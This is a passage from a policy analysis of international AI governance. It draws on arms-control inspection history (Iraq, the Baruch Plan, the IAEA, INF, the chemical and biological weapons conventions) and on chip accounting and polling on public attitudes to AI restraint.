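Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting it, and they need to visit ten military bases to have that chance. The inspected state can safely open only four, because inspectors at the other six would see where its air defences are weak. If visiting four bases gives inspectors only a 30% chance, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one. A sensor that gave inspectors a 60% chance from outside the bases would make an agreement possible.

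In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could safely admit as many inspectors as were needed to detect cheating. This assumes that enough access makes detection nearly certain. That may not be true for AI yet, because researchers still can't reliably tell what thousands of chips are doing, even from inside a data centre.

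Britain faced this trade-off between the world wars. The Admiralty opposed inspections in 1932 partly because they would reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany and would have learned how little help Britain could give. The great powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces, but they did limit battleships, in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They could do so because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the dockyard.

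The trade-off had worse consequences in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. To confirm that Iraq had none, they needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

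Coe and Vaynman believe the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to test, since some American leaders had other reasons to want Saddam gone. But the case shows why a government might refuse inspectors even when it has no banned weapons. The owner of a data centre used for both a large training run and an intelligence agency's software would have a similar reason to refuse.

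Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder if a neutral organisation inspects and reports only whether a state is complying, if satellites or other sensors can replace visits, or if both societies are fairly open. China is less open than the United States. In the Cold War, American officials wanted inspections because they thought the openness of their own society put them at a disadvantage, and the more secretive Soviet Union resisted. China might resist for the same reason.

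### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and a co-author later compared dual-use technologies on two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Inspectors have to see more when the two look alike. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more secrets unrelated to the treaty inspectors learn.

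| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s. Best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on spying or tightly limited visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. Agreements are possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. Almost no agreements |

They tested this on 24 military technologies. The only agreement they found in the bottom right group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

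A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos and launched its spacecraft from well-known sites. The two countries signed an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better spy satellites, but the satellites improved at about the same time as the Soviet Union separated its missiles from its spacecraft, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

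By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces relied on satellites for so many tasks that an inspection might expose many of their other secrets. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons. A bank and an army can use the same chips and even the same model, and the difference between civilian and military use may be visible only in the code or instructions. AI is also spreading through the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector who studied a system closely could learn about much more than the treaty covered. Vaynman and her co-author therefore expect limits on military AI to fail. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what others build, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

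This prediction goes beyond their evidence, which covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not supporting technologies such as microprocessors. It is also about military AI in general, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would apply to far fewer sites, and inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military or civilian. Frontier training might then be closer to nuclear technology, where inspections have worked. But a large data centre may hold data from a country's army and its banks, while a uranium plant reveals little about either.

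### How long did earlier agreements take?

| Agreement | First step | In force | Years taken | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | American proposal, 1946 | Never | | Proposed but never carried out |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Atoms for Peace speech, 1953 | 1970 | 16 | The IAEA inspects states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British draft, 1969 | 1975 | 6 | None |
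| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Talks from 1980 | 1988 | 8 | The two superpowers inspected each other |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | 1997 | 17 | An international organisation inspects all members |

The agreement without inspectors took the least time. Even six years would be slow for AI, because better algorithms could make a limit on training compute useless in one or two years.

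### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for an international inspecting body came less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and look for secret projects. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

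Baruch based his plan on an American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had deliberately left out enforcement. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he added specific penalties for violations such as illegally owning a bomb. He also insisted that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape them.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed its own plan, which would ban atomic weapons first. The United States would therefore have to disarm before anyone could check the Soviet Union. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, according to the press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Department of Energy's *international control*, an official American history, calls the plan "a dead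 letter by early 1947".

The argument over the veto was probably not the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who gave the Soviet reply to Baruch, concluded 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and did not expect the Americans to give up theirs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

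GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period, finds that even radical plans for international control can win broad support. Every member of the commission supported the Baruch Plan except two, which abstained, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. In 2026 most other countries can't persuade the United States to accept international control, and it has more to lose than the Soviet Union did in 1946 because it leads in AI.

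### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower tried a less ambitious approach in his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN in December 1953, when he proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for energy and medicine. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Countries that received its help agreed to let it check that they were not using that help to make weapons. Many members still value the help most. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that they are "in it for the carrots".

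The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, greatly broadened inspection. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to let the IAEA check all their civilian nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections.

This limits what we can learn from the IAEA about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Neither had to open its own weapons factories to inspectors, whereas an international body for AI would have to begin with the two strongest countries.

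The treaty does show how a state can benefit from being inspected. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. Inspectors in a nuclear plant would learn very little about the West German army.

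Iraq exposed a serious weakness in these inspections. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but after the Gulf War they discovered a large weapons programme it had hidden. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask about more of a country's nuclear work, visit undeclared sites and take samples there. CyberScoop treats this as evidence that a weak system can become stricter after a failure. But the change took six years and followed a war that gave inspectors unusual access to Iraq. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it.

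### When the superpowers inspected each other

The best example of rivals accepting inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could easily miss them.

The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans suggested monitoring only one missile factory on each side. A sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders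 also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

This sensor is an encouraging precedent for AI because it gave inspectors a yes or no answer and little other information. But it had to recognise a large object with a known shape. An AI inspector would need a similar answer about a calculation, which the owner can disguise or split between buildings.

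Mikhail Gorbachev's appointment as Soviet leader in 1985 probably helped too. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty during leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the treaty, and withdrew in 2019. Russia halted inspections of long-range weapons under a separate treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). New START expired in February 2026.

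### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from making, storing or using chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. They visit chemical factories and have watched countries destroy their weapons. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, which the suspect has no right to refuse. By 2025 no country had asked for one, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could prompt the accused country to retaliate.

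The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Armies had few uses for these weapons, which made them easier to give up. But civilian chemistry is everywhere, and companies worried about their trade secrets, so negotiators let factories cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see. Commercial secrecy alone may therefore be a manageable problem for AI, but AI has many more military uses than nerve gas.

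The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, beginning in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

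Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Biological Weapons Convention relied too heavily on what countries reported about themselves. Inspectors might have deterred some of the Soviet weapons work, but they could also have missed it, since the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. From 1995 to 2001, countries negotiated a draft agreement to add inspections. The United States rejected it, partly to protect its companies' confidential information.

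Members formed a new group in 2022 to discuss how to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system. His government may therefore be willing to use AI to enforce other international controls, even though it rejects international control of AI.

### Who acts when inspectors find a cheat?

Inspectors can report a violation but can't do much about it. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that both the IAEA and the OPCW rely on the UN Security Council and individual governments for serious penalties. One powerful state can't stop the IAEA from reporting a violation, because its board has 35 member countries and no vetoes, but a single veto in the Security Council can block the response.

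North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors discovering a violation themselves. In 1992 their samples showed that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let them visit two suspect sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

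The Security Council then imposed sanctions on North Korea, and China and Russia voted for them. The sanctions did not make North Korea disarm. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the expert panel that monitored whether countries were enforcing the sanctions.

**Iran.** An exiled opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. According to Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb if it decided to build one. Inspectors did not get routine access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this restriction, arguing that visits could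 have helped the United States choose targets.

The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to it. As American sanctions returned, Iran gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Brundage observes that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main findings, but this did not prevent a war. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards.

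The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way to restore UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. If a member of the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Such a rule could stop a veto from blocking a penalty, but powerful countries could still refuse to help enforce it.

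**Syria** joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some weapons and carried out more chemical attacks. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW, the body that enforces the convention, blamed the government for another attack, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members, who have no veto, then gave the organisation the power to identify attackers itself. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

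Russia itself is even harder to penalise. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after alleging a violation, which fits this view. The Iran deal does not fit, because the United States abandoned it while Iran was complying. A government considering an AI agreement could reasonably fear that its rival would cheat without consequences, or that it would comply itself and get nothing in return.

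The United States and China can each veto UN sanctions, so if one of them broke an AI agreement, the main penalty would be that the other would resume development. A developer could finish a large training run in 90 days, so the other country would have to respond much faster than governments did with Iran, where more than four years passed between the discovery of the secret nuclear sites and the first UN sanctions. Countries would probably need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a response and what the response would be.

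### Which nuclear inspection tools could work for AI?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 tools that the IAEA uses with possible AI versions. The IAEA combines reports from governments, evidence from its inspectors, and other information such as news stories and trade data, then looks for contradictions. Krawec considers how technically complex each tool would be for AI, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. The comparison discusses three examples in detail:

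| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, company announcements and shipping data on AI | High |
| Voluntary reports | Extra information from developers on compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Complete list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

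The public database is the easiest to copy because nobody needs a government's permission to build one. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day and labels it by country and facility, and analysts then remove mistakes. A similar database for AI development could help researchers notice that a company had bought far more chips than its announced projects needed, but it would miss anything the company kept secret.

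Voluntary reports would go further than the documents developers already publish about their models, but a company could leave out whatever it liked. Krawec thinks the threat of new laws might persuade companies to report more.

The hardware list gets a low rating for political reasons, since no organisation can require one. Technically, chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Inspectors compare a site's records with what they find:

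missing = opening stock + deliveries − removals − closing stock

If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and removes 500, inspectors should find 11,500. If they find 11,460, 40 are missing. By contrast, measurements of nuclear material are uncertain. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its total could be off by 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

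Counting chips would reveal less than counting plutonium, because a government has to take plutonium out of the stock to make a bomb, while a developer can use a chip for a forbidden training run and leave it in place for the next count.

Krawec points out that many other IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material, so they have no direct equivalent for AI. For example, a dust sample can reveal years later that a plant enriched uranium beyond the declared level. A chip carries no such trace of an old training run unless somebody kept a record. AI inspectors would have to replace these tools with the hashes, repeated calculations and sensors that researchers are still developing.

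### Is AI too different from uranium?

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is easy to copy. In CyberScoop's article, Paul Scharre of CNAS warns that one person could leak a model and end any control over it. Uranium, by contrast, has to be physically transported. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Governments had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima before they negotiated, but they still disagree about how dangerous AI could become.

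Brundage replies that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This is not quite fair, since it compares suppliers with countries that already have the bomb. Belfield's comparison of manufacturers supports the point better, because many steps in making AI chips have fewer suppliers than any controlled nuclear product.

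Having so few suppliers would make new chips easier to count. It would help less with older chips, and it wouldn't help against someone who had copied a finished model. The comparison with uranium therefore works best before a training run begins and gets steadily worse afterwards. Most of the key suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, so China would have to trust their records or build its own supply chain.

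Brundage also sees a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI inspector might know the location of the ten largest data centres but not that one company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to build a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though he is not sure.

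Robert Trager, a political scientist, raises a more basic objection. He told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security and could not replace with other weapons. The successful cases mostly fit this pattern. After the INF Treaty, both superpowers still had nuclear missiles on submarines and aircraft. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. If governments believe that nothing can replace frontier AI, they will be much less willing to limit it than they were to give up nerve gas or one class of missile.

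## Do people see AI as beneficial, and do they want it restrained?

The third explanation for why no inspecting body exists is that a government might lose votes by agreeing to limit AI if most people think AI improves their lives. This assumes that people see AI as beneficial and that those who do would rather not restrain it. In surveys, most people in China call AI beneficial, but most Americans do not. Large majorities of Americans also want safety rules and slower development, although Americans are almost evenly split on coordinating with other countries.

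### Which countries expect more benefit than harm?

The polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, 59% of them agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. But 52% agreed that these products and services made them nervous.

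Opinions differ greatly between countries. In Ipsos's 2022 survey, 78% of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, along with 71% in India, 65% in Mexico and 57% in South Africa. Only 37% agreed in Germany, 35% in the United States and 31% in France. Stanford HAI reports that by 2025 the share had risen by nine percentage points in China, 12 in Germany and 10 in France, which would put it at about 87%, 49% and 41% respectively. In the United States it was 39% in 2024.

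People in several poorer countries also use AI more at work. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks how people feel about AI instead of whether it is beneficial. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), it asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The medians across countries were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited. IT-Online notes that mainly excited people were not the largest group in any country. Axios' *Americans lead the world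 in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that half of Americans were mainly concerned and that only Italy had as high a share. That share was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%).

Americans have become more worried since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June 2026 were mainly concerned about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were mainly excited. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in a March Quinnipiac University poll thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. More Americans were also using AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So wider use hasn't made Americans as a whole more comfortable with AI, although the heaviest users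 may still like it most.

### Why surveys give different answers

A nurse might save an hour of paperwork a day with AI and still worry that her son will lose his job to it. Ipsos would count her among those who see more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew might count her as mainly concerned. Pew's results also depend on its middle option, which 42% chose. If Pew had removed that option and those people had split evenly, 55% would have been mainly concerned and 37% mainly excited.

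People are usually more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than on their country. Fox News found that 30% of American voters thought AI mostly hurt their personal lives and 26% thought it mostly helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 56% of people worldwide expected AI to save them time, but they were less sure that it would help their country's economy or job market.

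The questions also cover different kinds of AI. Ipsos asks about products and services, so many people probably think of chatbots, translation or film recommendations. Someone who likes these may still not want companies to build superintelligence. High scores for AI products are therefore weak evidence that people oppose limits on the largest training runs.

Online surveys can overstate support for AI in poorer countries. Suppose 30% of a country's people are well-educated city dwellers, and 80% of them like AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The true figure is 59%, but if well-educated city dwellers make up 70% of the sample, the survey will report 71%. The Melbourne and KPMG study had this problem in Nigeria, where its respondents were more urban and educated than the population. Its researchers found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education,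 but no adjustment can show how people without internet access would have answered.

China's survey results are harder to interpret because the government promotes AI and limits public criticism of its policies, and some people may doubt that their answers are anonymous. Experiments that hide individual answers have found less support for the Chinese government than direct questions have. Self-censorship probably inflates the figures on AI somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap with the United States. For example, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, which is hardly a political question.

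Questions about restraint would be more sensitive in China, and there is less evidence on them. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, and neither do Ipsos's figures on whether people trust their government to regulate AI. These surveys therefore don't show whether the Chinese public would welcome a limit.

### Support for rules, pauses and bans

Much of the polling on restraint comes from the United States, and several of the organisations behind it have positions of their own. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which worked with Gallup on a 2025 survey, wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Demand Progress, which published *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), is a progressive campaign group. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, two progressive members of Congress (Common Dreams,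 *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

News organisations have less of a stake in the answer. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Fox News (2026) polled voters in May. The table compares their results with those of the organisations that have taken a position. The Gallup figure comes from *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by Public Citizen, another group that campaigns for regulation.

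| Kind of restraint | What Americans supported or said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Public Citizen |
| Federal regulation | It will not go far enough | 41% | Stanford HAI |
| Proof of safety | Companies should have to prove that systems are safe before release | 76% | Demand Progress |
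| Slower pace | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | Los Angeles Times |
| Pause and ban | Advanced AI should pause for now, and superintelligence should be illegal | 68% | Common Dreams |
| International coordination | The United States should coordinate with other countries instead of acting alone | 51% | Fox News |

The polls from September and October 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach and warnings from AI companies. In the Associated Press poll, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News and the pollster YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop development completely.

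The same month, the polling firm Public First surveyed people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. It interviewed more than 2,000 people in each country between 13 and 15 September, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reports in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. About 30% to 40% wanted development to continue.

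These polls don't show that the incidents changed many minds, because the pollsters had not all asked the same questions before. Worry was already rising in the spring, and the wish for a slowdown is older. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

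More recently, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A larger share, 68%, supported the Sanders and Casar bill, but it combined a temporary pause, a new federal regulator and a permanent ban, so a voter who mainly wanted a regulator might have supported the whole bill.

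### How wording changes the result

Almost all Americans support AI safety rules in general, but they disagree about how much regulation is right. In the Gallup survey, 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. About a third weren't sure, and many of them would probably have picked a side if the poll had left out that option.

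Small differences in wording can change poll results. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Differences in the samples may account for some of the gap.

The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". That phrase makes AI sound dangerous, as it would almost anything. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but its sample was a reasonable size. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes 2,000 interviews between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

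A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for a leading question or for answer options that leave out what many people want. In a poll for Google, Ipsos (2026) asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Overall, 58% chose advances and 41% chose protection. But neither option suited people who want regulation to prevent accidents or cyberattacks, so the result is weak evidence of how many people support safety rules.

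Polls with the opposite slant can have the same problem. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between two policies at a time. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. This format usefully makes people compare policies, but it doesn't show how strongly they feel or whether they would accept a particular standard once they knew its drawbacks.

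Whether mentioning China reduces support for restraint depends on how pollsters word the question. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters chose careful development rather than rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in 2023 the AI Policy Institute put the argument for beating China to voters in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. Yet in the September CBS News poll, most Americans said the United States must develop AI faster than China.

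These answers may be less contradictory than they look. Many people want their country both to stay ahead and to be careful, and they only have to choose when a pollster asks them to. When Public First asked in September, most people in several of the six countries it polled accepted falling behind for the sake of safety. Almost half of 2024 Trump voters instead said the United States should not give up its lead, even if keeping it meant taking risks. These voters matter more to the current American government than the average respondent does.

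Many people also have opinions about AI that they rarely think about. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some of them may not have meant it literally, or may have thought nobody could prevent it. Either way, a politician could ignore them with little political risk.

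This may be changing. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. But people in this survey could probably choose more than two concerns, which makes them more likely to include AI.

### Do people want international oversight?

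People who want AI restrained at home do not necessarily want an international body to restrain it. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of American voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently, a difference well within the margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. Gallup found majority support for multilateral cooperation in developing AI, but people who support research with allies may still oppose letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

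"Coordination" is also vague, since it could mean a yearly meeting, shared technical standards or an agency that can stop a training run. A better survey question would ask whether people would admit foreign inspectors to their own country's data centres if China, or the United States, did the same. Some people who dislike global regulation might agree because this would also restrain a rival, while some who like cooperation might refuse once they heard about the inspectors.

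A body's leadership would probably also affect its public support. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This is a disadvantage for an American-led institution like the one OpenAI has supported, and for an organisation based in Shanghai. Governments might find an institution with European or more neutral leadership easier to defend at home, although Pew asked only about existing regulators.

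### Where people like AI and still want limits

India is the best example of a country where people see AI as useful and also want to restrain it. Few Indians are mainly concerned about AI, and most Indian employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study used it regularly. But in the Google survey, 54% of Indians preferred protecting industries through regulation to advancing science and medicine through AI. South Africans also leaned towards protection, whereas 71% of Nigerians and 66% of Mexicans preferred advances. Nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India, the most of any country Ipsos surveyed in 2025, while excitement rose by only two.

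Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* concludes from a survey of nine countries that Europeans use AI, see its benefits and want rules instead of bans. The Public First poll suggests that roughly half the people in the largest Western European countries would go further and accept a pause.

AI is widely seen as beneficial in China, Indonesia and Thailand, and probably in much of Latin America. Trust in government is also high in several of these countries. In 2025, 76% of Indonesians and 67% of Mexicans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Governments in such countries might therefore face little public resistance if they signed an agreement.

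The American public mostly does not see AI as beneficial. Americans do see value in particular uses, such as medical care, which 44% expect AI to improve over the next 20 years. But only 21% expect it to be good for the economy, and most want it to develop more slowly. Voters' enthusiasm for AI therefore can't be the main reason the US government rejects an international body, although their lack of interest in the issue may make rejecting one easier.

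## Does finding AI useful weaken support for restraint?

The idea that AI's usefulness makes an international body harder to create combines three claims: people who see benefits in AI judge its risks to be lower, people who use AI therefore oppose limits on it, and politicians act on what these people want. Each claim could be true while the next is false. A student who relies on a chatbot for every essay might think AI is fairly safe and still want the government to regulate it, and the government might not act on her opinion, whatever it is.

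### Does seeing a benefit make a risk look smaller?

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people tend to rate a technology they like as high in benefit and low in risk, and one they dislike as the reverse. But a useful technology isn't necessarily safe. If anything, risks and benefits should rise together, because societies tend to forbid things that are both dangerous and useless.

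*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether changing people's judgment of a technology's risks also changes their judgment of its benefits, and vice versa. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated it again.

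One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention any benefits.

Many students did not respond this way. The texts moved the intended rating in only half of all trials. In 45% of those, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, so the full pattern appeared in about 23% of all trials.

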